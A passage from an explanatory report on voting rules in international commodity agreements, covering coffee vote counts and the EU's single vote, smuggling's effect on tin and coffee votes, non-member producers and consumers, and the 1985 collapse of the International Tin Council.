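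Smuggling could shift votes between exporters, but it is hard to believe that anyone smuggled coffee for that reason. The 1983 agreement allocated about 850 of the exporters' votes in proportion to their exports to members. Suppose exporters together sell 60 million bags a year to members, and smugglers take 200,000 of those bags each year from a country that has filled its quota to a neighbour that has not. After four years the neighbour would have nearly three extra votes for coffee it had not grown. At $54 a bag, the people involved would make nearly $11 million a year.

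Comparing export and import records will not catch this kind of smuggling, because the neighbour's certificates name the neighbour as the origin and a customs officer in the importing country will normally copy that into the import record. The two governments' figures then agree, but both are wrong. The secretariat could check more reliably by comparing the neighbour's exports with its harvest, stocks and domestic consumption, but even in 2010 only Brazil, Costa Rica and El Salvador were supplying production and consumption estimates on time.

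Diverted coffee is easier to notice. If Germany records more coffee from Honduras than Honduras reports sending there, some of it may have left with papers naming a non-member as its destination. A small difference may only mean that a ship left in December and arrived in January.

Smuggled tin would have affected votes differently, because the tin council based most producers' votes on what they mined. Much of the world's tin came from small operators in South-East Asia. The council had no police powers, so each producing country had to control its own exports. When the council limited exports, a miner who had used up his allowance could sell more tin only by smuggling it.

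In 1978 Thailand officially mined about 26,000 tonnes of tin, out of roughly 160,000 for the seven producing members of the Fifth Agreement. If another 5,000 tonnes had left the country unrecorded, the council would have given Thailand about 24 votes too few. If another producer had then counted that ore as its own output, it would have gained votes. Thailand would also have contributed too little to the buffer stock, so the undercount would have benefited its government in that respect.

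### The missing Soviet figures

The Soviet Union mined a great deal of tin but used even more, and it joined the Fourth Tin Agreement in 1971 as a consuming member. Witzig reports that it published no consumption figures and so asked the council to estimate Soviet imports and base the country's votes on them. Net imports were about 7,500 tonnes in 1971. The council could estimate them without Soviet help, at least roughly, from the export records of the countries that sold the tin.

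This arrangement gave the Soviet Union many fewer votes than its estimated consumption would have. In 1979 it held 60 of the consumers' 1,000 votes. Witzig's table puts Soviet consumption at 21,000 tonnes in 1976, which would have given it about 102. Elsewhere he writes that the country could produce about 33,000 tonnes a year and that this was somewhat less than it needed. If the council had credited the Soviet Union with 33,000 tonnes, it would have had about 148 votes, as many as Japan would then have had. These vote estimates are approximate because they combine figures from different years. The gap between 21,000 and 33,000 tonnes shows why the council would not have wanted to base votes on a guess at Soviet consumption.

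Using imports as the basis was fairer than it looks, because a price rise would have helped Soviet mines as well as hurting Soviet users. It also made the Soviet contribution to the administrative budget smaller. The Soviet Union had asked for this arrangement, and Witzig does not describe any quarrel over it.

### Chinese tin sold through the Soviet Union

A much more serious dispute arose in the late 1950s over Soviet tin. The Soviet Union's own tin industry was young, but the country was exporting large amounts of tin to the West, most of which came from China.

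The tin council considered restricting imports from non-members while it negotiated with the Soviet government. Several consuming countries outside the agreement also agreed to limit their purchases. The United States refused tin from the Soviet Union on the grounds that it was really Chinese and therefore barred. The Soviet Union eventually agreed to keep its exports to "nonsocialist" countries below 13,500 long tons (13,717 tonnes). If that was a yearly limit, it still allowed exports equal to about 9 per cent of the tin used outside China and the Soviet bloc in 1959.

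Soviet exports fell to almost nothing in the early 1960s. Witzig notes that this coincided with the growing rift between the Soviet Union and China, so the settlement may not have caused much of the decline.

Neither country was a member at the time, so no votes depended on where the tin came from. The council cared because the extra tin made it harder to support the price. But the case shows a risk in basing producers' votes on exports. Under that rule, the Soviet Union could have earned votes by exporting Chinese tin if it had been a producing member. Counting domestic mine production avoids this, if someone can verify the figures.

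### Were the disputes about votes?

Few of the recorded disputes were openly about votes. Under the coffee agreements, governments fought over quotas, as Jamaica did after its quota was cut in 1982. The argument over Chinese tin was about the market price.

Tin producers and the United States also disagreed over how to value a US contribution to the buffer stock. In December 1979 a new US law allowed the government to donate up to 5,000 long tons of tin from its strategic stockpile. The Americans wanted the council to credit them with the market price on the day of the donation. The producers objected that the buffer stock would have to sell the tin at once, because the price was above the ceiling, and that the sale would push the price down. If the council credited the United States with $130 for tin that then sold for $120, the other contributors would have to cover the $10 difference when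 the stock was wound up. In October 1980 the two sides agreed to value the tin at its sale price.

The yearly check of the coffee figures gives members a more direct chance to argue about votes. In the twelve months before October 2022, three members queried differences between their own trade figures and the organisation's, and the secretariat resolved all three cases. The International Coffee Organization reports that the secretariat could neither explain nor resolve differences with other members. Its account does not name any of these countries or give the size of the differences, so some may have been too small to affect a single vote.

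Governments had good reason to argue about quotas before votes, because at $1.34 a pound, an extra 100,000 bags of quota was worth nearly $18 million a year in sales. Exporting those bags in a market of 60 million would have brought a country only one or two votes. A government might still have cared about votes because they helped it to win quotas, but it could argue for a higher export figure without mentioning votes.

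### Correcting the errors

| Error | Four-year average | Vote cap | Second data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong year | Cuts the effect to about a quarter | Helps only if the member is above the cap | Usually reveals it |
| The same undercount every year | No help | Helps only if the member is above the cap on both figures | Reveals it if the source is independent |
| False origin, year after year | No help | Little help | No help if customs copied the certificate |

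If the true number behind Ethiopia's round 2024 figure of 6.34 million bags was 5 million, votes based on 2024 alone would give Ethiopia about nine too many. The four-year average reduces the error to about two votes, but the wrong figure stays in the calculation for four years unless the secretariat corrects it.

A cap on votes can make an error in the trade figures harmless, as it did with the change in the EU's import figure in 2025. The EU was over the cap on either figure, so the other six importers had the same number of votes to share.

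But the cap makes errors in those six countries' import figures matter more. Without it, a million bags of imports would earn a country between seven and eight proportional votes. With it, the six share 304 proportional votes for only 23 million bags, so a million bags earns about 13. If Japan's imports were overstated by a million bags, Japan would wrongly gain more votes from the other five than it would without the cap.

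A second source is better than either rule for finding a persistent error, but somebody still has to decide which figure is right. The coffee council adopted a procedure for this in October 2022. It applies when the difference is large enough, either in bags or as a share of a country's trade, but sets no fixed threshold. The secretariat first tries to settle the difference with the member. If that fails, they choose an independent expert together and begin a three-way arbitration, which should take no more than four months.

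A dispute over figures may not be settled before the council approves the votes. If a member had objected to its figures on 1 September 2025 and gone straight to arbitration, the result could have come as late as the end of December, more than two months after the council met. The procedure has no rule for which figure to use in the meantime.

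## Why does the European Union vote as one member, and what does that do to the count?

The 27 states of the European Union vote as one member in the coffee and cocoa councils because they no longer run separate trade policies. The 1957 Treaty of Rome created the European Economic Community and gave it power over trade with the rest of the world, a power that later passed to the EU. In the tin council, European states had their own votes and did not always agree.

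### Was a commodity agreement trade policy?

The Community's trade power came from Article 113 of the treaty, later renumbered 133. The Community applied the 1976 coffee agreement from October 1976, and the Council of the European Communities cited Article 113 when it made rules on certificates of origin. But national governments doubted that the article covered agreements with a buffer stock, which cost public money and were partly a form of aid to poorer countries.

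In 1978, while governments were negotiating an agreement on natural rubber, the European Commission, the Community's executive, put the question to the Court of Justice. The Council, where the national governments sit, argued that the rubber agreement was partly a matter of development aid and general economic policy, which the states still controlled. In Opinion 1/78, delivered in October 1979, the Court mostly sided with the Commission. It held that trade policy had to include commodity agreements, because governments were now regulating whole markets by agreement and a trade policy confined to older tools such as tariffs would gradually become worthless.

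The Court made an exception that depended on who would pay Europe's share of the rubber stock, which governments had not yet decided. The Community could join alone if it paid from its own budget, but if the states paid, they were entitled to a part in the decisions and had to join alongside it. The states eventually paid, so both joined.

The Council and the Commission agreed in 1981 on a working arrangement, known as PROBA 20, to avoid repeating this argument for every commodity. The Community and its member states would take part in commodity agreements together, settle a common position beforehand and send one delegation, regardless of which of them had the legal power.

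Once commodity bodies stopped running buffer stocks, EU member states had less reason to join separately. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 18 November 2002* (2002) approved the 2001 cocoa agreement on the Community's behalf, under the trade-policy article. The official reason for doing the same with the 2007 coffee agreement was that cooperation on the coffee trade was a matter for the Community alone, according to EU Monitor's *Council Decision on the signing and conclusion by the European Community*.

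### Adding up the states' votes, or counting one member

Under Article 56 of the *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)*, the Community could cast its member states' votes on matters within its powers. It had as many votes as the states held in total, so each state's basic votes still counted. On other matters, the states voted for themselves.

The coffee agreement now in force, printed as the European Union's *International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2008), instead calculates the EU's votes as if it were one country. The cocoa agreement contains both rules. In the text attached to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), Article 4 gives the EU the sum of its states' votes, while Article 10 treats it as a single member. The two methods can give different totals, because a state that imports almost no cocoa would still add the minimum of five votes to the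 sum.

| Agreement | How Europe's votes are calculated | Basic votes | Vote cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin, Sixth | Sum of the states' votes | One set per state | 450 per member |
| Coffee, 2007 | Combined imports of all the states | One set | 666 |
| Cocoa, as amended in 2022 | Both rules appear | None for importers, but a minimum of five votes | EU exempt |

The tin council's rejection of a price increase in January 1978 shows how much a common vote can matter. West Germany was the only Community state among the five countries that blocked it. On the 1979 figures, the five had 543 of the consumers' votes, and without West Germany they would have had 465, too few to block. The increase could therefore have passed if the whole Community had voted for it, while a common vote against it would have given the opponents at least 732 votes.

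### Why did the EU's coffee imports seem to jump?

The International Coffee Organization's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2024/25* (2024) put the EU's average imports at 80.1 million bags. A year later the figure was 104.3 million. Both figures are four-year averages, and they have three years in common. Unless someone revised the data for those three years, EU imports in 2024 would have had to exceed those in 2020 by nearly 97 million bags, which is close to a year's combined exports from all the exporting members.

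A clerical error is by far the most likely explanation for the 104,289,764 bags that the International Coffee Council printed for the EU in the October vote table. In July 2025 the International Coffee Organization put the EU's average at 81,214,653 bags, and none of the four years was above 84.4 million. The other six importing members' averages in the October table add up to 23,075,111 bags. Adding the EU's July average gives exactly the figure printed for the EU, so somebody seems to have entered the total for all seven importers in the EU's row. The table's grand total then counts the other six twice.

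The match depends on Japan's revised average, so whoever made the mistake probably made it after correcting Japan's figure. The wrong number was already in the International Coffee Council's first version of the table, dated 22 September 2025, and the International Coffee Organization reprinted it in March 2026.

The mistake changed nobody's votes, because the EU was above the cap on either figure, but it does affect estimates of the cap's effect. The EU's true share of the seven members' imports is about 77.9 per cent, not 81.88, so without the cap it would have about 756 votes instead of 795. Japan would have about 71 votes without the cap instead of 59, so the cap gives it 28 extra votes rather than the 40 calculated earlier.

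Trade between EU states probably inflates the EU's figure every year, but it does not explain the jump. The coffee tables count imports "from all sources", which could include other EU states. On the July figures, the seven importing members bought 104.3 million bags a year, while the exporting members sold 105.2 million to the whole world. If every imported bag had come straight from a producing country, almost nothing would have been left for the United States and other buyers outside the agreement. Exporters outside the agreement and Vietnamese exports missing from the figures would account for part of this shortfall. The rest is probably coffee that the tables count twice, for example when it lands in Belgium and then goes to Austria.

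The cap again limits the effect of this problem. The EU would keep its 666 votes unless its average fell below about 50 million bags, so the tables could include as many as 31 million bags of internal trade without changing any votes. In cocoa, the treaty should prevent the problem by defining an import as cocoa that enters a customs territory, since the EU is a single customs territory.

### What can 666 votes do?

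The EU can block any coffee proposal by itself because a decision now needs 70 per cent of the votes cast on each side. The 1983 agreement eventually allowed a proposal to pass over the opposition of a single member, but under the present rules a proposal that fails a second vote is not approved, even if only one member opposed it.

If all seven importing members vote, the EU is 34 votes short of carrying their side alone. Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom or Switzerland could each supply those votes, but Norway and Tunisia have only 27 between them. The EU's Shapley value, its chance of supplying the deciding votes, is 80 per cent. Norway and Tunisia each have a value of zero, and the other four countries each have 5 per cent, even though Japan has 99 votes and Switzerland has 54.

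Abstentions make it easier for the EU to pass a proposal. If Switzerland abstains and the other five importers vote against, the EU wins by 666 votes to 280, just over 70 per cent of the votes cast. A proposal that the EU supports fails only if all four of the larger importers vote against it.

The EU can also prevent a decision by staying away, because a quorum requires the presence of members holding two-thirds of the votes on each side. If there is still no quorum after two postponements of at least two hours each, the matter moves to the next session.

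In cocoa the EU is even stronger. In October 2021 it held 929 of the importers' 1,000 votes, and a decision needed only two-thirds of that total. But it counted as one member where the rules required a minimum number of members. A special vote is valid only if a majority of the importing members are present, and there were only three. Russia and Switzerland could have prevented one by both staying away, although they had just 71 votes between them. The EU also could not call a special session of the council alone. That takes any five members, or two with at least 200 votes each, so the EU would have needed Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana or any four other members to join the request.

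### Deciding Europe's position in advance

The EU settles its position before the coffee council meets. A meeting agenda from the Council of the European Union (2025) includes preparations for the coffee council that October. If governments disagree on a trade question, a position normally needs the support of 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Coffee imports don't count in that calculation, so a country that buys a lot of coffee has no more say than an equally populous country that buys little.

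A member of the coffee council cannot split its votes, so states outvoted inside the EU still add to the votes it casts in the council. Suppose countries that buy 60 per cent of the EU's coffee favour a proposal and win the internal vote. They buy about 47 per cent of the importing members' coffee, but the EU casts all 666 of its votes for the proposal. With Switzerland's support, the proposal has 720 votes and passes on the importers' side, though the countries that favour it buy only about half of the importing members' coffee.

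Settling its position early may also make the EU harder to bargain with. Its delegates may have to consult 27 governments again before accepting a change, while Japan's delegates have to consult only one.

### What changed when the United Kingdom left?

By the 2022/23 calculation, the International Coffee Organization was listing the United Kingdom separately, with average imports of about 5.2 million bags. The UK now has 71 votes of its own. The EU lost no votes, because its imports still put it well above the cap without Britain's, so the UK's votes came from the other five importers.

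| Importing member | Votes in 2025/26 | Votes if the UK were still in the EU (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 666 | 666 |
| Japan | 99 | 127 |
| Russian Federation | 83 | 107 |
| United Kingdom | 71 | – |
| Switzerland | 54 | 69 |
| Norway | 15 | 17 |
| Tunisia | 12 | 14 |

If the EU and the UK vote together, their 737 votes are enough to carry the importers' side without any other member. When the UK was part of the EU, the cap on a single member's votes left them with too few to do this. In March 2026 they had 766 votes, because the council had suspended Russia's and Tunisia's voting rights over unpaid contributions and the UK's total had risen to 100.

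The UK also pays for its votes, contributing £86,336 for 2025/26, or £1,216 a vote. The other five importers together pay that much less than they would if the UK had no votes of its own, because they have fewer votes.

The UK had no such vote in the cocoa council in October 2021, when the EU, Russia and Switzerland held all the importers' votes.

### Should a customs union have one vote?

The best argument for a single vote is that the EU trades as one bloc. Once coffee has cleared customs in Antwerp, it can go to Vienna without crossing another customs border, so national import figures depend partly on which countries have ports. The International Coffee Organization (2005) put average imports for 2001 to 2004 at 3.9 million bags for Belgium and Luxembourg and 1.5 million for Austria. Some of the Belgian coffee was presumably on its way elsewhere. An individual EU state also cannot promise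 to restrict imports, because the EU sets the import rules.

Other importers would have fewer votes if the EU's 27 states joined the coffee agreement separately, though they can object that they have little influence when the EU votes as one member. Each state would bring its own set of basic votes, and none would be anywhere near the cap. Together the states would have about 785 votes, and the other six importers would have 215 instead of 334. Japan would have about 62.

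When the EU votes as one member, the other importers lose the chance to win over European governments one at a time. If its states voted separately, Japan could seek support from Finland or Portugal when Germany refused. As it is, Japan has to persuade the EU as a whole. The cap on the EU's votes also saves it about £110,000 a year, at £1,216 a vote, and the other importers make up the difference.

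The coffee rules handle this better than the cocoa rules. They cap a member at 666 votes and set a threshold of 70 per cent, so the EU normally needs at least one partner to reach it. The cocoa agreement has no such check on the EU. It caps a single country at 400 votes but exempts the EU and any "Member group", meaning several countries that join as one on terms the council accepts. Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana could ask to form such a group, which would hold roughly 600 or more of the exporters' votes.

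## What happened when large producers and consumers stayed outside?

In 1978 Malaysia mined about 60,000 tonnes of tin, a quarter of the world's 235,000. The next year it held more than a third of the producers' votes in the Fifth Tin Agreement, because votes depended on each producer's share of the members' output and the seven producing members mined only about 160,000 tonnes. China and Brazil were outside the agreement, and the Soviet Union had joined as a consumer.

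The table below applies the five-vote formula to the 1978 output figures in Witzig. The vote count in the first row differs slightly from Malaysia's actual 363 votes because the council used figures from other years.

| Producing members | Malaysia's votes (approx.) |
|---|---|
| The seven actual members | 367 |
| With China, counting only its exports | 354 |
| With China, counting all its output | 325 |
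| With China and Brazil, counting all their output | 311 |
| With China, Brazil and the Soviet Union, counting all their output | 264 |

Malaysia needed 334 votes to block a two-thirds decision on its own. If China had joined with all its output counted, Malaysia would have lost that veto. Malaysia would have kept the veto if the council had counted only China's exports, which were between a fifth and a quarter of what China mined.

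### Brazil, China and Bolivia

Brazil's tin output grew from about 200 tonnes in 1962 to 7,000 in 1978. Witzig reports that Brazil stayed out of the Fifth Agreement because it feared export controls would damage its young industry. The council based each country's quota on its latest four quarters without controls, and Brazil's output had been rising by about 25 per cent a year. After two years of growth at that rate, a country held to its old level could have sold 56 per cent more than its quota allowed.

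Brazil took part in the talks on the Sixth Agreement. Witzig, writing in 1981, thought Brazil now considered its tin industry strong enough to join, but it stayed out. *The changing face of Latin America's tin industry* (Mayo and Casteel, 1986) reports that a Malaysian delegation visited Brazil in September 1985 to try again to persuade it to join, and that Brazil declined.

China's reasons for staying outside are less clear. It had little tin to sell abroad, except in the years when its tin reached the West through the Soviet Union. Bleiwas, Sabin and Peterson's *Tin Availability-Market Economy Countries* puts its exports at 5,486 tonnes in 1978 and 3,259 in 1983. Membership could also have been expensive. If all its output had been counted, China would have owed about 11 per cent of the producers' compulsory buffer stock contribution, which was some 2,200 tonnes of tin or the equivalent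 in cash.

Bolivia bargained by threatening not to ratify the Fifth Agreement. This threat was part of the reason the council set up a panel of four producers and four consumers to review the price range twice a year. Bolivia still did not get the prices it wanted, and in July 1979 it voted against an increase because it thought the increase was too small.

Bolivia then stayed out of the Sixth Agreement. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, says only that Bolivia and the United States each decided that the agreement did not serve their interests. Bolivia's reason was most likely price, because its mining costs were high. It doesn't seem to have objected to regulating the market, since in 1983 it joined the Association of Tin Producing Countries, a new producers-only body.

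### Why did the United States join only once?

The United States attended every United Nations tin conference from 1950 but at first refused to join, largely because it wanted to manage its strategic stockpile as it chose. By 1955 the stockpile held 350,000 tonnes, about two years of world consumption.

The United States reversed its policy of staying out in 1975, for foreign policy reasons. A task force of government departments had voted against joining the Fifth Agreement. The Treasury saw no benefit and expected to lose flexibility in selling stockpiled tin. The State Department argued that joining would improve relations with developing countries, and the president agreed. In 1976 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported another argument for joining, which was that membership might win other consuming countries' support for stockpile sales.

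In the talks on the Sixth Agreement, the Americans wanted to abolish export controls and rely on a buffer stock of 70,000 tonnes, with compulsory contributions from both producers and consumers. The producers wanted to keep the controls and proposed a stock of 30,000 tonnes. The final treaty kept the controls and provided for a stock of 50,000 tonnes, 20,000 of which the council was to finance by borrowing.

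The two sides also disagreed about basic votes. The producers proposed giving every member 15 instead of five, and the Americans responded by proposing one.

| Votes on 1979 shares | 15 basic votes | 5 basic votes | 1 basic vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 201 | 257 | 279 |
| United States, Japan and West Germany together | 403 | 500 | 538 |
| Malaysia | 347 | 363 | 368 |
| Bolivia | 185 | 189 | 190 |

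The producers' plan would have taken away the three big consumers' power to block a price change, while the American plan would have let those three approve one for the consumer side without any other consumer's vote. Neither plan would have changed the producers' votes much.

The Sixth Agreement kept five basic votes for a bloc of normal size, so the United States would have had roughly as many votes as before. Witzig wrote before the Americans decided to stay out, so his account shows what they asked for but not which refusal mattered most to that decision. He says that the deadlock over export controls and the buffer stock prevented negotiation on the other issues, including votes.

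The stockpile also made membership less valuable to the United States. In 1979 the US government planned to sell up to 10,000 tonnes of tin a year, more than 5 per cent of consumption outside China and the Soviet bloc. At the elasticities given earlier, that much extra supply would lower the price by 6 to 10 per cent. As a member, the United States had to consult the council about such sales. In March 1982 Malaysia's minister for primary industries accused the United States of breaking its promises and sabotaging the agreement by flooding the market, according to Multinational Monitor's *Tin Producers and Buyers Battle on the International Market* (1982).

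### More votes each, but a smaller stock

The six producers that eventually joined the Sixth Agreement mined just over 57 per cent of the tin produced outside the centrally planned economies in 1983. Bleiwas and colleagues calculate that including Bolivia and Brazil would have raised that share to more than 80 per cent. The six still shared all 1,000 producer votes. Based on 1981 output, Malaysia would have had about 405 of them, some 70 more than if Bolivia had joined.

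Absences changed the consumers' side even more. The United States, the Soviet Union and the eastern European members of the Fifth Agreement all stayed out. On 1979 consumption shares, the European Community's members would have gone from 304 votes to about 560, enough for a simple majority on their side, and Japan from 165 to about 320. (These estimates ignore the small amounts of tin used by some new members.)

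However, nobody made up an absent country's contribution to the buffer stock. Governments were supposed to contribute the equivalent of 30,000 tonnes, but those that joined provided only 20,000. The remaining members therefore had more say in a council that had less money and less control of the market.

Britain had serious doubts about joining without Bolivia, Brazil and the United States. Mallory explains that it joined anyway to keep some consumer influence over the producers and to improve its relations with Malaysia. The consumers prepared to join accounted for little more than half of consumption, short of the 65 per cent required, so the treaty took effect only provisionally.

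Large countries that stay outside can even prevent an organisation from starting. Reuters' *Commodity Pacts More Oriented Towards Market*, a survey from about 1987, reports that a United Nations fund to support commodity agreements was not yet operating because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it.

### How outsiders gained

A producer outside an agreement can sell as much as it likes while other countries' export limits keep the price up. Suppose an outsider can mine 10,000 tonnes of tin a year at a cost of $5,000 a tonne, and the free-market price is $10,000. If members' export quotas raise the price to $11,500, the outsider's annual profit rises from $50 million to $65 million. If it joins and accepts a 20 per cent cut, it can sell only 8,000 tonnes, and its profit is $56 million even if its own cut raises the price further, to $12,000.

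Brazil's experience was similar. Mallory says the tin council's members cut their exports by almost 40 per cent for three years, while exports from Brazil, which was not a member, rose by more than half in 1984 alone, to 14,278 tonnes.

| Mine output (tonnes) | 1980 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 61,404 | 38,000 |
| Thailand | 33,685 | 20,000 |
| Indonesia | 32,527 | 25,000 |
| Brazil | 6,900 | 17,700 |

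The six producing members together mined about 47,500 tonnes less in 1984 than in 1980. Brazil's extra output replaced more than a fifth of that drop, but Brazil's growth did not reduce any member's votes.

A producer that stays outside an agreement risks helping to destroy the arrangement that supports its price. A Malaysian minister warned in September 1985 that Brazil's refusal to limit output could contribute to a market collapse. But Brazil had the lowest mining costs in the world, so it had less to fear from low prices than the countries asking it to cut back.

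Coffee buyers outside the agreement gained too. Based on the price gap estimated earlier, they saved about $54 a bag. A country that bought a million bags a year would have paid $54 million more each year as a member. In return, it would have received its basic votes plus about 15 of the importers' 1,000 votes, assuming a market of 60 million bags.

This discount depended on other importers staying in the agreement. If every importing country had joined, exporters would have had no outside market for cheap surplus coffee.

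Malaysia had become the world's fourth-largest cocoa producer without joining the cocoa agreement. Reuters reports that importing members insisted on letting the buffer stock manager buy up to 15 per cent of his cocoa from non-members, partly to keep lower-quality Malaysian cocoa from undermining the market. This gave Malaysia another buyer without requiring it to accept the agreement's obligations.

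### American withdrawals and a late arrival

The State Department told Reuters that the United States had stayed out of the cocoa agreement because its price ranges were unrealistic and did not protect consumers. The United States still belonged to the coffee agreement at the time. Its latest withdrawal from the coffee organisation took effect on 27 June 2018, after 90 days' notice.

The United States' absence still affects the coffee votes. If it rejoined with imports of 25 million bags a year, the importers' votes would change as follows, based on the EU's July 2025 import average.

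| Importing member | Votes in 2025/26 | Votes with the United States (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 666 | 608 |
| United States | – | 191 |
| Japan | 99 | 58 |
| Russian Federation | 83 | 49 |
| United Kingdom | 71 | 42 |
| Switzerland | 54 | 33 |
| Norway and Tunisia together | 27 | 19 |

The EU would fall below its cap. It would still have far more votes than any other importer, but it could no longer win a vote among the importers with only Japan's support. The American contribution would be about £232,000 a year at the 2025/26 rate, so the cost is unlikely to be keeping the United States out.

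Indonesia seems to have joined the cocoa organisation only under the 2010 agreement. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Decision of the meeting convened pursuant to Article 57, Paragraph 3* (2012) lists Indonesia in an annex with Brazil, Cameroon, Costa Rica and Ghana, but gives no reason for the delay. By then the agreement had no export quotas or buffer stock, so members no longer had to limit sales or pay to support the price.

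In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the tropical timber organisation, the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and UNCTAD, but no coffee or cocoa body. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says the 66 bodies operate against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. That explanation is too general to show whether votes influenced any particular withdrawal.

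### Would more votes have brought them in?

The United States' 400 votes in the 1962 coffee agreement reassured the Senate committee about joining, which is some evidence that votes can help persuade a country to join. But the United States bought about half the coffee. In tin its share was only 28 per cent, so even votes in strict proportion to its share would have left it 50 short of a veto.

| Country | Main objection | What more votes could have done |
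|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Fifth Tin Agreement | Export controls on a growing industry | Blocked the controls, but only with about a third of the producers' votes |
| Bolivia, Sixth Tin Agreement | Probably floor prices below its costs | Little, because consumers could still refuse an increase |
| United States, Sixth Tin Agreement | Export controls and too small a buffer stock | Made controls easier to block, but not enlarged the stock |
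| United States, cocoa | Unrealistic price ranges | Helped to block increases, but not changed the range in the treaty |

Brazil would have had only about 45 votes in 1979, even with all its output counted. It would have needed more than seven times as many to protect itself from quotas, and no formula based on market share could have justified that. A promise to exempt its exports from quotas until its industry had grown would have addressed its fear more directly. But the other producers would have had little reason to offer one, since an exempt Brazil could sell as freely as it did outside the agreement.

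Brazil also stayed out of the producers' association, where consumers had no vote, which is another reason to doubt that the voting formula kept it out of the tin agreement. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had announced in June 1982 that other producers would be welcome, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Asian tin nations forming producers' pact* (1982). In the late 1980s the association tried to limit its members' exports to 96,000 tonnes a year. Brazil and China, then two of the world's largest producers, were still not members in 1990. Thoburn, in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, concludes that their sales did much to make the limits ineffective.

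## Why did the International Tin Council collapse in 1985, and did its voting rule contribute?

The tin council's members mined 74 per cent of the world's tin in 1980 but only 52 per cent in 1984, according to Mallory, partly because Bolivia had left and partly because Brazil's output was growing. The council kept trying to hold up the world price anyway. On 24 October 1985 it ran out of money, with gross liabilities to banks and metal brokers of almost £900 million.

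### A surplus and a floor price that did not fall

*The International Tin Market and Public Policy* (Rogers, 1990) reports that production of tin metal exceeded consumption by about 110,000 tonnes between 1978 and 1983, despite export controls. That is about 18,000 tonnes a year, or 9 per cent of world output in 1980. At the elasticities given earlier, a price 10 to 18 per cent lower would have closed that yearly gap in the short run. The underlying surplus was probably larger, because export limits were already holding back some production.

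In 1981 tin consumption fell to 85 per cent of production, yet late that year the council raised its price range. Malaysia had been secretly buying tin to push up the price, as its government admitted in 1986. Mallory thinks the buying misled both producers, who kept mining too much, and the council, which set a floor price it could not defend.

The Fifth Agreement was still in force when the council approved that increase, and the United States was still a member. The Sixth Agreement began in July 1982 with the prices it inherited. (Mallory also refers to an increase in 1982, which may be the same one.)

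The council restricted exports from April 1982, but Brazil and smugglers replaced much of the lost supply. In 1984 Brazil exported 14,278 tonnes of tin, and smugglers in South-East Asia sold roughly as much. The council's buffer stock manager bought 51,665 tonnes in 1982, nearly 30 per cent of a normal year's world consumption, then 2,415 in 1983 and 6,727 in 1984.

### Who paid for the buffer stock?

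Under the Sixth Agreement, producers and consumers were each to finance half of the normal stock of 30,000 tonnes, and governments within each group paid according to the percentages that determined their votes. The council was to borrow the money for another 20,000 tonnes, with tin and, if necessary, government guarantees as security.

Governments provided only 20,000 of the 30,000 tonnes, probably because of a clause in Article 22 of the *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)*. While the treaty was in force only provisionally, the clause capped each member's contribution at 125 per cent of what it would have owed if every country on the negotiators' list had joined. If the consumers that joined accounted for 53 per cent of the consumption on that list, they owed at most 0.53 × 1.25, or about two-thirds, of their 15,000 tonnes. That is roughly 10,000 tonnes, and the producers had to contribute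 only the same amount.

When other countries stayed out, the treaty limited how much a member's contribution could rise but not how many votes it could gain. On the 1979 figures, Japan's votes nearly doubled when the United States and others stayed out, but its contribution could rise by no more than a quarter.

The council also began the Sixth Agreement with plenty of tin and little cash. Members could pay their first contribution by transferring their holdings in the old buffer stock. That stock held 49,385 tonnes, of which 27,666 went to the new agreement, according to SUNS (1987), a news service covering trade and development. The other 21,719 tonnes stayed under the Fifth Agreement for eventual disposal. Rogers gives 62,823 tonnes as the most tin the manager could control. This limit probably included the leftover tin, since 40,000 tonnes for the new stock plus the leftover 21,719 is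 61,719.

### Buying tin with borrowed money

To keep buying, the manager pledged tin to banks, which lent him 70 to 75 per cent of its value. He bought more tin with the loans and pledged that too. If banks lend a fraction r of the tin's value, a starting stock of T tonnes can grow to T ÷ (1 − r) tonnes.

Suppose the buffer stock manager starts with 10,000 tonnes of tin worth £10,000 each, or £100 million. If banks lend him 75 per cent of the value of his tin, he can keep borrowing to buy more until he holds 40,000 tonnes worth £400 million and owes £300 million. If the price then falls by 10 per cent, the tin is worth £360 million and the banks will lend only £270 million against it, so he has to find £30 million. A 25 per cent fall leaves him with nothing after repaying the banks.

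He also bought tin for future delivery. Such purchases counted towards his limit, so he used "special borrows", in which a broker bought tin for immediate delivery and sold it to the council for later delivery. The broker owned the tin until then, and the council paid interest and commission. These deals kept the tin off the market and out of the council's published holdings.

Exchange rates made all this more dangerous. The council set its floor price in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the US dollar, but it borrowed mainly in pounds. As the dollar rose, the floor went from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985. Each tonne bought at the floor therefore cost over 40 per cent more in pounds, although the tin the buffer stock manager had pledged as collateral was also worth more.

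In April and May 1985 the pound recovered, and the sterling price of tin fell. Banks asked for more security and brokers for larger deposits, and the manager could not meet all their demands.

### The last months

People close to the market could see the danger well before this. In February 1984 a Bank of England official warned representatives of the London Metal Exchange, where the manager did much of his trading, not to assume governments would rescue the buffer stock. A few brokers stopped dealing with the council, but most continued.

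At the end of March 1985 the council allowed the manager to trade below the floor price without lowering the floor. In May its executive chairman told members that the market could collapse, that the tin might not cover the debts, and that members would have to pay any shortfall.

On 20 September the manager asked governments to pay to finance the stock. The tin producers' association began planning a contribution of £60 million. One producing country offered to pay part of its share early, but the money never arrived. The banks then froze the council's credit, and on the morning of 24 October the manager telephoned the exchange to say he was suspending operations. The exchange stopped trading tin the same day.

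A confidential auditors' report, leaked in December, put the council's gross liabilities at £897 million. The council owed about a third of this to sixteen banks and other financial institutions and the rest to brokers. Much of the debt to brokers was presumably for tin that the council had agreed to buy but had not yet received. Rogers's lower figure for the debts, more than £300 million, is close to what the council owed the banks.

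| The council's position on 24 October 1985 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
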